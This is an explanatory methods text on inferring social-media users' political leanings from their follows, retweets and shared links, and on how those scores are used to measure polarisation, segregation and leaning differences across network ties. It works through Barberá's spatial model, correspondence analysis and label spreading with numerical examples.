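# Estimating political leanings in social-network data and measuring leaning differences across edges

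## What a political leaning score is and how it is attached to a network

A political leaning score is a number or label that places a social-media account on a political scale, usually from left to right. Researchers use these scores to find out whether people online mostly connect with their own side, and whether a change to a platform alters that. Platforms rarely publish their users' politics, so researchers estimate each account's leaning from its visible behaviour, such as the accounts it follows or the news it links to. They then compare the leanings of the two accounts joined by each link in the network. Scores below run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with 0 in the middle.

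### Accounts, follows and retweets

A social-network dataset lists accounts and the links between them. Network researchers call each account a node and each link an edge, or tie. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a standard review of who associates with whom, uses "node" for any person, organisation or other entity that can have ties to others, so a newspaper's account is a node too. Many edges have a direction. If Ann follows Ben, Ben's posts can appear in Ann's feed, but Ann's need not appear in Ben's.

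Much of the research concerns Twitter (now X), where edges commonly represent follows or retweets. A follow is a subscription to another account's posts. It may be years old, and it does not show that the follower still reads those posts. A retweet shares someone else's post with the retweeter's own followers. It is better evidence that a particular post reached a particular person, and researchers often treat it as an endorsement, though people also retweet posts to mock them. Because one account can retweet another many times, retweet edges are often weighted by the number of retweets.

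Posts travel from the account being followed or retweeted to the person who follows or retweets it, but the edges in a dataset may point the other way. Aslay, Matakos and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing the diversity of exposure in a social network*, draw the edge from the followed account to the follower, in the direction posts travel. Lahoti, Garimella and Gionis (2017), in *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter*, draw a retweet edge from the retweeter to the original poster, against that direction. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions will mistake an account's audience for its sources. For example, a politician who follows only party colleagues but has followers from every camp would appear to follow every camp and have only colleagues as followers.

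Lahoti and colleagues also describe an undirected edge between two users who follow some of the same accounts. Its weight increases with the number of accounts they both follow. Users joined this way may never have seen each other's posts.

### What the number stands for

A political leaning score is a number that researchers infer, because social-network datasets do not record leanings. Papers call it "leaning", "ideology" or "polarity" almost interchangeably. These terms are ambiguous because the score may represent a person's general ideology, their party, their stance on one issue or their media diet.

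Ideology is an outlook that runs across many issues. Lahoti and colleagues follow political science in representing it as a line from extreme liberalism to extreme conservatism. This representation only works if people's opinions on different issues are correlated. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, imagine a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme by tossing a coin. The public would be evenly split on each issue, but knowing a person's view on abortion would not help predict their view on school prayer. A stance score on any one issue would still be meaningful in that population, but an ideology score would be close to meaningless, and averaging over enough issues would put nearly everyone near 0.

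Scores based on party and scores based on ideology can also diverge. The sociologist Kenworthy (2025) argues that Americans have sorted themselves more cleanly into the two parties without moving away from the centre on policy. Party scores would reflect that sorting, while scores based on policy views could stay unchanged across the whole population. A media-diet score describes what someone reads or reacts to. For example, *Decoding Political Polarization in Social Media Interactions* (2024) assigns each Facebook user the most common leaning among the rated news pages they interact with.

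An invented account shows how far the four can spread. Suppose @millrace belongs to a farmer in Iowa.

| What the leaning stands for | Facts about @millrace | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Registered Republican | +1.0 |
| Ideology | Conservative on taxes and guns, liberal on health care and immigration | +0.1 |
| Stance on one issue | Campaigns against a pipeline that most local conservatives want | −0.9 |
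| Media diet | Links mostly to public radio and a centre-left city newspaper | −0.4 |

Now suppose @millrace follows a Democratic county official who is fighting the same pipeline and who scores −1.0 on party and −0.9 on the pipeline. By party, this edge spans the entire scale. It is a cross-cutting edge, meaning that its two ends fall on opposite sides of a chosen dividing point, here 0. By stance on the pipeline, the gap is zero and the edge joins two allies. Both descriptions are correct, but a study goes wrong if it estimates one of these quantities and draws its conclusion about another, for instance by treating a media-diet score as if it were a vote.

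All four also describe what a person shows in public. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023) point out in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance* that social-media data capture the opinions people express, not the ones they hold privately.

### Polarisation, segregation and exposure diversity

With leanings on the nodes and a list of edges, a researcher can measure several things that often go by the same name.

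Polarisation here means how far apart the leanings are, or how clearly they form separate camps, regardless of who is tied to whom. DiMaggio and colleagues separate the spread of opinions from their bimodality, the degree to which people gather around two positions with few in between. Two tight camps at −0.1 and +0.1 are strongly bimodal but hardly spread out. DiMaggio and colleagues also distinguish polarisation as a state (how divided opinion is now) from polarisation as a process (whether the division is growing). Polarisation also differs from extremeness. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that a population entirely at one end of the scale is as extreme as one split evenly between the two ends, but only the split population is polarised.

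This section concerns ideological polarisation rather than affective polarisation, which is people's liking for their own side and hostility to the other. Hohmann and colleagues note that measuring affective polarisation requires information about whether relationships are friendly or hostile, which a leaning score does not provide.

Segregation is the degree to which ties or audiences are sorted by leaning. It is usually discussed alongside homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected at a higher rate than dissimilar people. Even without this tendency, group sizes alone produce some like-minded contact. If 80% of accounts lean left and 20% lean right, and ties form at random, then about 68% of ties will join two accounts on the same side (0.8² + 0.2²). About 80% of a typical left-leaning account's contacts will share its leaning, compared with 20% for a typical right-leaning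 account. McPherson and colleagues call this part baseline homophily and anything above it inbreeding homophily. They warn against reading the excess as pure preference, because workplaces, neighbourhoods and shared traits such as education bring similar people together without anyone choosing contacts by politics.

A network can be high on polarisation and low on segregation, or the reverse:

- **High polarisation, low segregation:** half the accounts sit at −1 and half at +1, and ties form at random, so about half of all ties cross the middle.
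- **Low polarisation, high segregation:** half the accounts sit at −0.1 and half at +0.1, and no tie joins one half to the other.

Hohmann and colleagues simulated a version of the high-polarisation case by pushing the opinions in a random network further and further towards the extremes of the scale. The assortativity, the correlation between the leanings at the two ends of each tie, stayed near zero.

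*Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) describes exposure diversity as the extent to which audiences are exposed to, discover and engage with diverse content. It separates this from the diversity of outlets and of available content, since people may not see much of the variety on offer. Studies measure exposure diversity in quite different ways. Aslay and colleagues use the range between the leftmost and rightmost leanings a user encounters, including the user's own. Someone at −0.5 who receives fifty posts at −0.5 and one at +0.7 scores 1.2 out of a possible 2. That score indicates fairly diverse exposure, but the share of posts from the other side, about 2%, indicates very little.

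What a person could see also differs from what they did see. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and they call the posts from those sources potential exposure. Meta reported that content from followed sources made up only 30–40% of what people viewed in their Facebook feeds in 2021–2022. Posts from followed sources therefore leave out most of what users viewed, and they include many posts that the platform's ranking system never showed.

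Older evidence from offline networks suggests that segregation and exposure diversity may not track each other closely enough for one to substitute for the other. McPherson and colleagues cite correlations of only 0.47 to 0.63 between measures of how diverse a person's contacts are and measures of how much those contacts differ from the person.

The terms "polarisation" and "segregation" have no settled definitions. Bal and Bojanowski (2026), in *netseg*, a software package for such measures, observe that the literature sometimes conflates the two. They define polarisation as a structural split of a population into opposed groups, which already includes some separation. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) goes further and scores polarisation by the ideological distance between *connected* users, while also requiring that the network be fragmented into communities.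 If half the accounts are at −1, half are at +1, and no ties connect the two halves, opinion is as divided as it can be and the network is split in two, but the distance score is zero because every connected pair agrees. Random ties would raise the score. Two papers that define polarisation differently can therefore report opposite trends from the same data without either being wrong.

### The chain of choices

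Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, describe three usual stages in measuring division in a network: define the network, divide it into communities (typically two), and compute a measure. When accounts have positions on a scale, the researcher has more to choose: a signal, a set of accounts, a scale with a dividing point, a kind of edge and a summary.

There is some evidence that such decisions affect conclusions. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies of echo chambers, settings in which repeated contact with like-minded people or sources reinforces a person's views. Of these, 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies of homophily in network data tended to find echo chambers, while studies of the content people meet across all their media, many of them surveys, tended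 not to. This pattern is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the studies also differ in platform and country. The reviewers also left "content exposure" and "selective exposure" out of their search terms, so the tally probably undercounts studies from the more sceptical tradition.

Researchers can estimate an account's political leaning from its follows, retweets, news links or text, and these signals can give different results for the same account. The signal can also overlap with what a study is trying to measure. For example, some spatial models infer a user's position from the accounts that user follows. If a study then uses those positions to test whether people follow others with similar positions, its result is partly circular.

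A method can score only the accounts that leave enough political traces. If it scores one account in five, and ties form at random, only 4% of ties have a score at both ends. In practice the share is likely to be higher because active users connect with one another, but the ties with two scores are then those of the people most involved in politics. Lahoti and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that methods with reported accuracies above 90% depend on politically active users. Discarding accounts that seem too moderate to classify also empties the middle of the scale, which makes the remaining leanings look more polarised.

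**The scale and the dividing point.** If 0 divides left from right, a tie between accounts at −0.1 and +0.1 is cross-cutting and a tie between accounts at −0.9 and −0.1 is not, although the second pair is four times as far apart. Adding 0.15 to every score reverses both classifications. In countries with several large parties, it may be unclear where to put the dividing point, or whether one scale is enough. A researcher who rescales each year's scores to the same overall spread can no longer see whether the spread grew. Which side gets negative scores also varies, and Hartmann and colleagues report scales on which −1 means conservative and +1 means liberal.

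How mixed a network looks depends on which interactions count as edges. People may follow opponents to keep an eye on them but retweet only allies, which makes the follow network look more mixed than the retweet network. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese platform Weibo in which retweeting was associated with polarisation and commenting with consensus. Weighting also affects the result, because counting every retweet can let a few very active accounts dominate, while counting each pair of accounts once gives daily retweeting the same weight as a single retweet.

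Whether a platform appears to have become more divided can depend on which summary statistic the researcher reports. Suppose that over five years every account moves from a score of ±0.2 to ±0.8, staying on its own side, and no ties change. The share of cross-cutting ties and the correlation between the scores of tied accounts stay the same, but the average absolute gap across ties quadruples.

A summary also needs a baseline, because several popular measures give high scores even to random networks, as Preti and colleagues point out. The usual baseline is a null model, a randomised version of the network used to estimate the score expected by chance. Most measures of segregation and structural polarisation use a random network with the same density of ties, which Bal and Bojanowski consider a notoriously low bar. Scores are also difficult to compare between groups. Stępień, Janik and colleagues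 (2026) tested seven families of measures in *Whose Polarization Is It?* and found that minorities systematically scored as more polarised than otherwise equivalent majorities. When opinions formed through social influence, a minority's score could also change because the majority had grown, even if the minority's own ties stayed the same.

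## Leanings inferred from whom people follow

Political scientists have long used legislators' recorded votes to estimate their political positions, called ideal points. These are the positions that best explain the voting record, so two senators who nearly always vote the same way will have ideal points close together. *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (Barberá, 2015) applies this idea to Twitter by treating the decision to follow or not follow a political account as a vote. The method needs only a list of political accounts, called reference accounts, and a record of who follows them.

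### The spatial following model

Barberá assumes that people prefer to follow politicians whose positions are close to their own. The probability that user i follows political account j is

P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹( aⱼ + bᵢ − g(xᵢ − yⱼ)² )

Here x is the user's position and y is the account's. The term a adjusts for the account's popularity, since a president attracts more followers than an obscure member of Congress at the same position. The term b adjusts for the user's interest in politics, since some people follow three politicians and others two hundred. The constant g controls how quickly the probability falls with the distance between x and y. The inverse logit, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the sum s in the brackets into a probability.

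Suppose Dana's position is −0.5 and Eli's is +0.5, both have b = −1, and g = 2. For Dana and a right-wing senator at +0.7 with a = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 − 1 − 2 × (−1.2)² = −3.38, which gives a probability of about 3%. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

| Reference account | Popularity (a) | Position (y) | Chance Dana follows | Chance Eli follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
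| Left-wing senator | 0.5 | −0.7 | 36% | 3% |
| Right-wing senator | 0.5 | +0.7 | 3% | 36% |
| Right-wing president | 3.0 | +0.7 | 29% | 87% |

In practice, the researcher knows who follows whom and has to infer the positions from that. A user at Eli's position is about 11 times as likely as one at Dana's to follow the right-wing senator, but only 3 times as likely to follow the president. Following an obscure politician is therefore much better evidence of leaning than following a famous one. For famous accounts, not following is often stronger evidence than following. Dana, for example, is over five times as likely as Eli not to follow the president.

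Barberá combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities across all the reference accounts. This treats a user's follow decisions as independent after accounting for position, popularity and interest, which is convenient but not obviously true. If a user follows a senator and the platform then suggests the senator's party colleagues, the next five follows add less information than the model assumes, and the score looks more certain than it should.

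### Fixing the scale

Only the gap between x and y enters the formula, so adding 5 to every position changes nothing. Doubling every position makes each squared gap four times as large, but dividing g by four cancels this out. Multiplying every position by −1 swaps left and right without changing the squared gaps. The follow data therefore cannot determine the zero point, the size of a unit or which end is the left, so the researcher has to choose all three.

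One way to fix the scale is to pin a liberal legislator at −1 and a conservative one at +1. Another is to fix the spread of the positions. Barberá reports scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across users. Fixing the spread doesn't determine which end of the scale is left, so Barberá starts the estimation with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing politicians at +1, which is usually enough to stop the scale from flipping.

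On such a scale, scores can go well beyond ±1, and 0 marks the average user in the sample, who may not be a centrist. Liberals were the majority in Barberá's American sample. If a sample leans left of the electorate, 0 also falls left of the electorate's centre, and a study that uses 0 as the dividing point will count some ties between the centre-left and the centre as cross-cutting. Barberá also estimated each country separately, so a gap of 1.0 between two Spanish users may not represent the same difference in leaning as a gap of 1.0 between two Germans. Users who follow politicians in several countries could in principle link the scales, but such users are few.

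The follow probabilities also stay the same if every user's position doubles and every account's position halves, with suitable changes to a and b. The term −g(x − y)² expands to −gx² − gy² + 2gxy. The first piece depends only on the user, so b can absorb it, and the second depends only on the account, so a can absorb it. Only the third depends on both, and doubling x while halving y leaves it unchanged. Dana could therefore move from −0.5 to −1 and the left-wing senator from −0.7 to −0.35 without changing any probability in the table, even though Dana would go from slightly more moderate than the senator to much more extreme.

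Barberá also assumes that popularity and interest follow bell curves that do not depend on position, which prevents such trades. Without this assumption, the trades could stretch all the gaps between users by the same factor, but they could change the gaps between users and politicians in other ways too. A finding that politicians are more extreme than their followers therefore depends partly on the bell curves.

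### Samples and two-stage estimation

Barberá's American reference list has 318 accounts with more than 5,000 followers each. It includes national politicians, parties, media outlets and journalists who tweet about politics. In November 2012, about 32.9 million accounts followed at least one of them, but many were inactive, automated or foreign. Barberá kept users who

- had sent at least 100 tweets, including one in the past six months,
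- had at least 25 followers,
- appeared to be in the United States,
- followed at least three of the reference accounts, and
- had mentioned Obama or Romney at least three times in the three months before the 2012 election.

This left 301,537 users, under 1% of the original followers. Barberá also studied five European countries without applying the last filter, and between 3% and 13% of followers remained there.

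The American model has more than 600,000 unknown values and is fitted to about 96 million follow decisions, so Barberá estimates it in two stages. The first stage uses a random sample of 10,000 users who follow at least ten reference accounts to estimate the accounts' positions and popularity. It relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which steps through many candidate sets of values and spends more time on those that fit well. The spread of the candidates gives each score a margin of error. In the second stage, Barberá holds the accounts' values fixed and estimates each user separately, so the work can be split across many processors. For users who went through both stages, the two estimates correlated at 0.999.

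Barberá compares these users to a large panel of experts, each of whom supplies a little information about where the politicians stand. On this view, it matters little that the panel is unrepresentative. This defence works for estimating politicians' positions but not for studying ties between ordinary users, because in those studies the panel members are the people being studied.

### Correspondence analysis

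Markov chain Monte Carlo is too slow for very large networks. Barberá, Jost and colleagues (2015), in *Tweeting From Left to Right*, scored 3.8 million Twitter users with a faster substitute, correspondence analysis. *Estimating Ideal Points of British MPs Through Their Social Media Followership* (2023) sets out the steps for a table with one row per user and one column per member of parliament (MP), with a 1 wherever the user follows the MP and a 0 elsewhere:

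1. Divide every cell by the total number of follows. Call the new value of a cell p.
2. Add up each row to get the user's share of all follows, r, and each column to get the account's share, c. If users and accounts matched up at random, the expected value of a cell would be rc.
3. Replace each cell with its standardised residual, (p − rc)/√(rc), which shows how far the cell departs from that expectation.
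4. Apply singular value decomposition to the table of residuals. This splits the table into separate patterns, each with one number per user and one per account, and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. Dividing the first pattern's numbers by √r for users and √c for accounts gives their positions.

Step 3 adjusts for how popular each account is and how many accounts each user follows, roughly as a and b do in the spatial model. Suppose the table contains 1,000 follows, and a user who made four of them follows both a famous account with 200 followers and an obscure one with 10. Random matching predicts 0.8 of a follow for the famous account and 0.04 for the obscure one. The residuals are about 0.007 and 0.152, so following the obscure account counts roughly twenty times as much. Step 4 then approximates each residual by multiplying a number for the user by a number for the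 account, much as the spatial model reduces to the product xy. Unlike the spatial model, correspondence analysis does not produce a margin of error for each user.

New users are easy to add. The researcher keeps the accounts where they are, averages the positions of those the new user follows, and multiplies the result by a constant. The function *supplementaryRows* (Greenacre, Nenadic and Friendly, 2020), modified by Barberá, projects new users onto an existing scale. A related function, *estimateIdeology2*, also rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By default it adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to avoid spikes where many users would have the same score. Two people who follow the same politicians will therefore show a small leaning difference unless the researcher turns the noise off.

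Because a score is an average, someone who follows only one politician gets that politician's score. Of the 4.46 million users who followed at least one of 591 British MPs, more than half followed only one. The British estimates for MPs came closest to experts' placements when the analysis included only users who followed at least three MPs. The estimates failed when it included only users who followed several hundred, presumably because such users follow MPs of every party.

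### How reference accounts define the scale

In both methods, the only information about politics comes from the researcher's choice of accounts. The same calculations applied to a list of football clubs would produce a scale of football loyalties. Barberá hand-picked politicians, think tanks and news outlets with clear positions, including some at the extremes. He had considered deriving groups from the whole Twitter network, but rejected this because people also cluster by traits unrelated to politics.

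Even when the scale uses only politicians' accounts, it can reflect region more than ideology. When the British analysis included MPs from nationalist parties, such as the Scottish National Party, their estimated positions shifted sharply because region mattered more than ideology in determining who followed them. The positions of other parties' MPs with seats outside England also shifted. The analysis therefore built the scale without the nationalist MPs and the users who followed only them, then projected both groups onto it as if they were new accounts.

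In the British data, the first dimension accounts for 3.6% of the variation in follows and the second for 2.1%. Low figures are normal for a table that is mostly zeros, but they show that much besides ideology affects which MPs people follow. *Estimating Ideal Points of British MPs Through Their Social Media Followership* suggests geography and seniority as possible influences. A list of reference accounts can also go out of date as politicians retire and their audiences change.

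In the United States, party and ideology are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which the scale measures. Barberá argues that it measures ideology, partly because state averages track survey measures of liberal opinion more closely than they track the presidential vote.

An account can also have two different scores, one based on who follows it and one based on whom it follows. *Ideology Detection for Twitter Users with Heterogeneous Types of Links* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) scored accounts by the members of Congress they followed, mentioned and retweeted. The *Wall Street Journal* scored left of centre, although the media directory used for comparison labels it conservative. Gu and colleagues explain that its links to the two parties were balanced, as one might expect of a newspaper that covers both. A score based on its followers could well have been different. In a study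 of ties, mixing the two kinds of score would produce leaning differences that reflect the method rather than the accounts.

### Beyond one dimension

The single dimension in Barberá's model is the one that explains the most variation in whom people follow. This works well in the United States, where people's economic and social positions are highly correlated. Even there the fit is imperfect, because views on trade have long been only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide, and distrust of elites does not always correspond to it.

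In most of Europe, economic and social positions are less closely connected, and political scientists usually describe party competition with two dimensions. A single scale may blend the two dimensions. Barberá suggests this may be why some outlying parties, including the Dutch Party for Freedom on the right and Germany's Die Linke on the left, appeared closer to the centre than experts place them. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats nearly overlapped with the Conservatives, perhaps because the two parties were then in coalition.

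A single scale can still work when there are many parties, however. *Recovering the French Party Space from Twitter Data* (Briatte and Gallic, 2015) applied Barberá's model to 418 French politicians and 17,934 of their followers. The parties' left-to-right order largely matched expert surveys, except for the Communists and two mixed groups of small parties. Briatte and Gallic suggest that these exceptions arose because few Communist politicians used Twitter and the mixed groups contained politicians with quite different views.

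Singular value decomposition returns further dimensions but does not label them. One way to interpret them is to compare them with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on general ideology and on specific issues. *Your most telling friends* (2021) does this for members of the French parliament and their followers, and finds that the first dimension corresponds to left–right economics and the second to attitudes towards European integration.

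Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025), in *A political cartography of news sharing*, adapted a procedure by Pedro Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues to build a similar space for Germany. They started with 433 MPs and the 1.2 million users who followed at least three of them, and used correspondence analysis to give every MP and user a position on several dimensions. They dropped the second dimension because it tracked MPs' follower counts, and kept the first and third. A dimension can therefore still reflect popularity, even though step 3 of correspondence analysis is supposed to remove its effect.

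They then averaged the positions of each party's MPs and rotated the whole space in one-degree steps to find the angle at which the two axes best matched the expert survey. The horizontal axis had to match the general left–right placement, while the vertical axis could match any of 32 other items. Four of these matched almost equally well: anti-elite rhetoric, opposition to European integration, views on the EU's internal market, and trade protectionism. The final vertical axis combines all four, and its correlation with each is above 0.9.

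These correlations are less impressive than they look. With only seven parties, and the best match picked from many angles and 32 items, some high correlations are likely to arise by chance. The survey also places only parties, so it cannot confirm that the axis orders individual users of the same party correctly on Europe or trade.

Even so, the second axis separates groups that look similar on a left–right scale. The market-liberal Free Democrats and the right-wing populist AfD are the two rightmost parties in the German space, but they are at opposite ends of the vertical axis. Suppose a Free Democrat supporter is at (0.6, −0.5) and an AfD supporter is at (0.8, +0.9), where the first number is left–right position and the second is position on the anti-elite, EU-sceptical axis. They are only 0.2 apart on the left–right axis, so a tie between them looks like one between allies, but they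 are 1.4 apart on the second axis. A researcher can combine the two differences into a single distance, but must first decide how much weight to give each axis. With equal weights, the distance here is about 1.41.

### Whether following means agreeing

Follow-based scores depend on people mostly following politicians they agree with. Barberá argues that they do, because opponents' posts can be unpleasant to read and every account a person follows takes attention away from others. Barberá concedes that following a politician is a smaller commitment than donating to a campaign or voting in a legislature. People also follow politicians because they are famous, because they post useful news, or because they are opponents worth watching.

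Some of these motives distort the estimates little. The popularity term accounts for fame as long as it attracts people from all sides about equally, and the interest term accounts for a general interest in political news. Following opponents to monitor them is a bigger problem because it depends on political position. A user who follows only the left-wing and the right-wing senator in the table above gets a score near 0. This user could be a moderate, a political reporter or a committed partisan who monitors the other side. If the user is a partisan, their ties to like-minded friends would appear to span half the scale. Similarly, a politician's estimated position moves towards the centre when many opponents follow them.

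Gu and colleagues show that this happens with real accounts. Follow links alone could not separate the television hosts Rachel Maddow, a liberal, and Megyn Kelly, whose retweets placed her in a very different position. To measure how informative each kind of link was in general, they fitted a model that used one set of positions per user to explain that user's follows, mentions and retweets of members of Congress. The model gave more weight to the kinds of link that those positions predicted well. Retweets received a weight of 1.117, mentions 1.035 and follows 0.866. When Gu and colleagues added a million random links as a fourth kind, the random links received 0.59 and follows 1.02, which was well above the random links but still below retweets and mentions.

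The weights measure how well each kind of link fits a shared set of positions, which is not quite how well it reveals someone's politics. In the same study, follows alone sorted accounts into liberal and conservative almost as well as retweets alone. Follows may therefore be good enough to tell whether someone is liberal or conservative, but less reliable for estimating their position within that group.

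Barberá's data also show how much following can differ from endorsing. Of Barack Obama's 21.5 million followers in November 2012, 21.2 million had not retweeted him since mid-August. Most people retweet very little, so this is not evidence that they disagreed with him. But a third of the 460,000 users who did retweet him in that period did not follow him. If most of those retweets were endorsements, follow lists miss a good deal of support.

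The assumption is weaker still for ties between ordinary users. In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined follows among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. Living near each other was the strongest predictor of a follow. Similarity in age and in race or ethnicity also mattered, while party mattered relatively little. This is compatible with Barberá's model, which uses only follows of political accounts, and it supports the decision not to derive a scale from the whole network. But it counts against an extension Barberá proposed, which would score people who follow no politicians by the politically interested users they follow. Those scores could reflect location and age as much as politics.

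## Leanings inferred from what people retweet and which news they share

Retweets and shared news links show what a person chose to pass on, which is usually a stronger sign of approval than a follow. However, fewer people retweet or share news than follow accounts.

### Communities in a retweet network

Researchers can estimate leanings without a list of politicians by finding groups of users who mostly retweet one another, then reading some of their tweets to learn each group's politics. Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, did this with tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 congressional elections in the United States. They started with two popular hashtags, #p2 for progressives and #tcot for conservatives, and added others that often appeared in the same tweets, which gave them about 252,000 tweets from 45,365 users. They analysed only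 the 18,470 users in the largest connected part of the retweet network, where a chain of retweets joins every user to every other.

Community detection divides a network into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. Conover and colleagues set the number of groups to two and used an algorithm called label propagation. It gives each user a starting label, then repeatedly changes it to the most common label among the accounts connected to that user by retweets. The result can depend on the starting labels, so the researchers took those from a different community-detection method and ran the algorithm 100 times. The runs produced very similar groups.

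An algorithm set to find two groups will find two even in a random network. Conover and colleagues therefore also ran theirs on 1,000 shuffled versions of the retweet network, in which each user kept the same number of ties. The real network split more cleanly than the shuffled ones, by about 11 standard deviations. The network of who mentioned whom split far less cleanly.

The groups have no political meaning yet. One of the researchers read the tweets of 1,000 randomly chosen users and coded each user as left, right or undecidable. An outside judge independently coded 200 of these users and agreed closely on who was left and who was right, but less well on who was undecidable. A second researcher then coded all 1,000, and a user counted as left or right if either researcher could tell.

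Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues (2012) give the political make-up of the two groups in *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity*. Of the coded users in the group of 7,115, 93% were on the right and 1% on the left. Of the coded users in the group of 11,355, 80% were on the left and 9% on the right. They then used group membership as a proxy for political affiliation, with a reported accuracy of 87%.

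This method assigns each user to a side but doesn't measure how far they lean. Its errors can also be uneven. If the coded users are typical of their groups, the left group contains about 990 right-leaning users, while the right group contains about 85 left-leaning ones. Some of the 990 probably ended up in the left group because they retweet people on the left, so labelling them as left would hide some of the users who retweet across the political divide.

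### Label spreading from known accounts

Label spreading starts from seeds, which are accounts whose politics the researcher already knows, and passes their labels along retweet ties. Yang, Xie and Wu (2023) used it in *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* to score people who tweeted about COVID-19 in eight countries. Their seeds were politicians, labelled by the political position Wikipedia gives their parties. They joined two users with an undirected edge if either had retweeted the other, weighted the edge by the number of retweets, and dropped most edges that could easily have arisen by chance. They left out retweets with an added comment because the comment may be hostile.

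In a simple version of the algorithm, each account holds an amount of left label and an amount of right label. A seed starts with 1 unit of its own side's label, and everyone else starts with nothing. In every round, each account updates both amounts:

new amount = α × (average of its neighbours' amounts, weighted by retweets) + (1 − α) × (its own starting amount)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, determines how much an account takes from its neighbours. The rounds continue until the amounts settle. If an account ends with L of the left label and R of the right label, its score is (R − L)/(R + L).

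Suppose five accounts form a chain and α is 0.5. A left-wing politician and Fay have four retweets between them, Fay and Gus have three, Gus and Hana have one, and Hana and a right-wing politician have four. In the first round, only the politicians' neighbours receive anything. Four of Fay's seven retweets connect her to the left-wing politician, so she gets 0.5 × 4/7 = 0.286 of the left label. Hana gets 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.400 of the right label. In the second round, Gus gets 0.5 × 3/4 × 0.286 = 0.107 of the left label from Fay and 0.5 × 1/4 × 0.400 = 0.050 of the right label from Hana, so his score is −0.36. The table gives the amounts after they settle and the scores for a larger α.

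| Account | Left label (α = 0.5) | Right label (α = 0.5) | Score (α = 0.5) | Score (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing politician | 0.592 | 0.004 | −0.99 | −0.59 |
| Fay | 0.184 | 0.009 | −0.91 | −0.44 |
| Gus | 0.070 | 0.035 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Hana | 0.009 | 0.254 | +0.93 | +0.52 |
| Right-wing politician | 0.004 | 0.627 | +0.99 | +0.64 |

The standard algorithm averages the neighbours slightly differently, but it gives the same scores here because the two politicians have equally many retweets.

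The main advantage of label spreading is that it gives a score even to users like Gus, who has no retweet tie to a politician. In the United States, for example, Yang, Xie and Wu had 593 politicians with Twitter accounts and a retweet network of 946,436 users.

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change which side anyone is on, but it cuts the leaning difference between Fay and Hana from 1.84 to 0.96, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Yang, Xie and Wu chose α separately for each country by hiding some politicians' labels and finding the value that best predicted them. This method favours an α that puts people on the correct side, whether or not the distances between them are accurate. As with follow-based scores, leaning differences may therefore not be comparable between countries. They also found that few users who retweeted people in several countries switched sides from one country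 to another. This supports comparing sides across countries, but it is much weaker evidence that distances are comparable.

The choice of seeds seems to matter less for which side a user is placed on. When Yang, Xie and Wu replaced the American politicians they had used as seeds with users who had posted strongly partisan hashtags, 93.4% of the 600,146 users scored both ways stayed on the same side.

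Yang, Xie and Wu warn that the scores measure neither how extreme a person is nor the probability that they lean one way. Suppose a sixth user, Ivo, has only one retweet in the network, of a post by Fay. With α at 0.5, his score is −0.91, the same as hers, but he may be a moderate who liked a single post about school meals. The left label makes up 95% of his total, but this doesn't mean he has a 95% chance of being on the left. To get a probability, the researcher would have to label a sample of users by hand and find what share of the users with each score lean left.

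For the same reason, a chart of these scores is easy to misread as evidence of strong views. In most of the eight countries, the scores formed two humps, one on each side of 0. This indicates that most of the people scored retweet mainly from one camp, but most of them could still hold mild views.

Label spreading also works on ties other than retweets. In *Whose Advantage?*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people with political hashtags in their profile descriptions as seeds and spread the labels through a network based on shared followers. This can reach people who seldom retweet, but it depends on audiences being sorted by politics, while the retweet version depends on people mostly retweeting their own side.

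### Continuous scores from retweets

A more direct method counts how often a person retweets each of two opposed sides. With R retweets of the right and L of the left, the score is again (R − L)/(R + L). Someone with nine retweets of the right and one of the left scores +0.8. If they keep retweeting in the same proportions, their next political retweet has probability p = 0.9 of coming from the right, and the score equals 2p − 1.

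Each side can be represented by a single person. Stanford News describes research that inferred users' leanings from whether they retweeted Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, and reports that users rarely retweeted both. When so few users retweet both sides, almost everyone scores −1 or +1, and the continuous scale adds little to a two-way label.

Even when people do mix, p does not measure how extreme they are. Suppose Jo retweets only one centrist Republican senator, while Kim retweets nine far-right accounts and one left-wing critic of free trade. Jo scores +1 and Kim +0.8, which places Jo further right. The formula counts every account on the right alike, so it measures how consistently a person retweets one side, not how extreme that side's accounts are. It also does not account for the amount of evidence, because one retweet out of one gives the same score as a hundred out of a hundred.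 Adding one imaginary retweet for each side changes these two scores to +0.33 and +0.98. This is more cautious, but it makes people with little data look moderate.

A researcher can also estimate positions by applying correspondence analysis to a table of retweets instead of follows, with a column for each influential account. These can be the accounts of journalists and activists as well as politicians. Accounts retweeted by the same people get similar positions, so a far-right commentator and a centre-right one can get different positions if different people retweet them.

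This method works only if some people retweet accounts from both sides. If nobody did, the first dimension would separate the sides perfectly and give everyone on the same side the same score. The more segregated the retweets are, the less meaningful score differences between people on the same side become, at least on that dimension.

### Averaging the outlets a person shares

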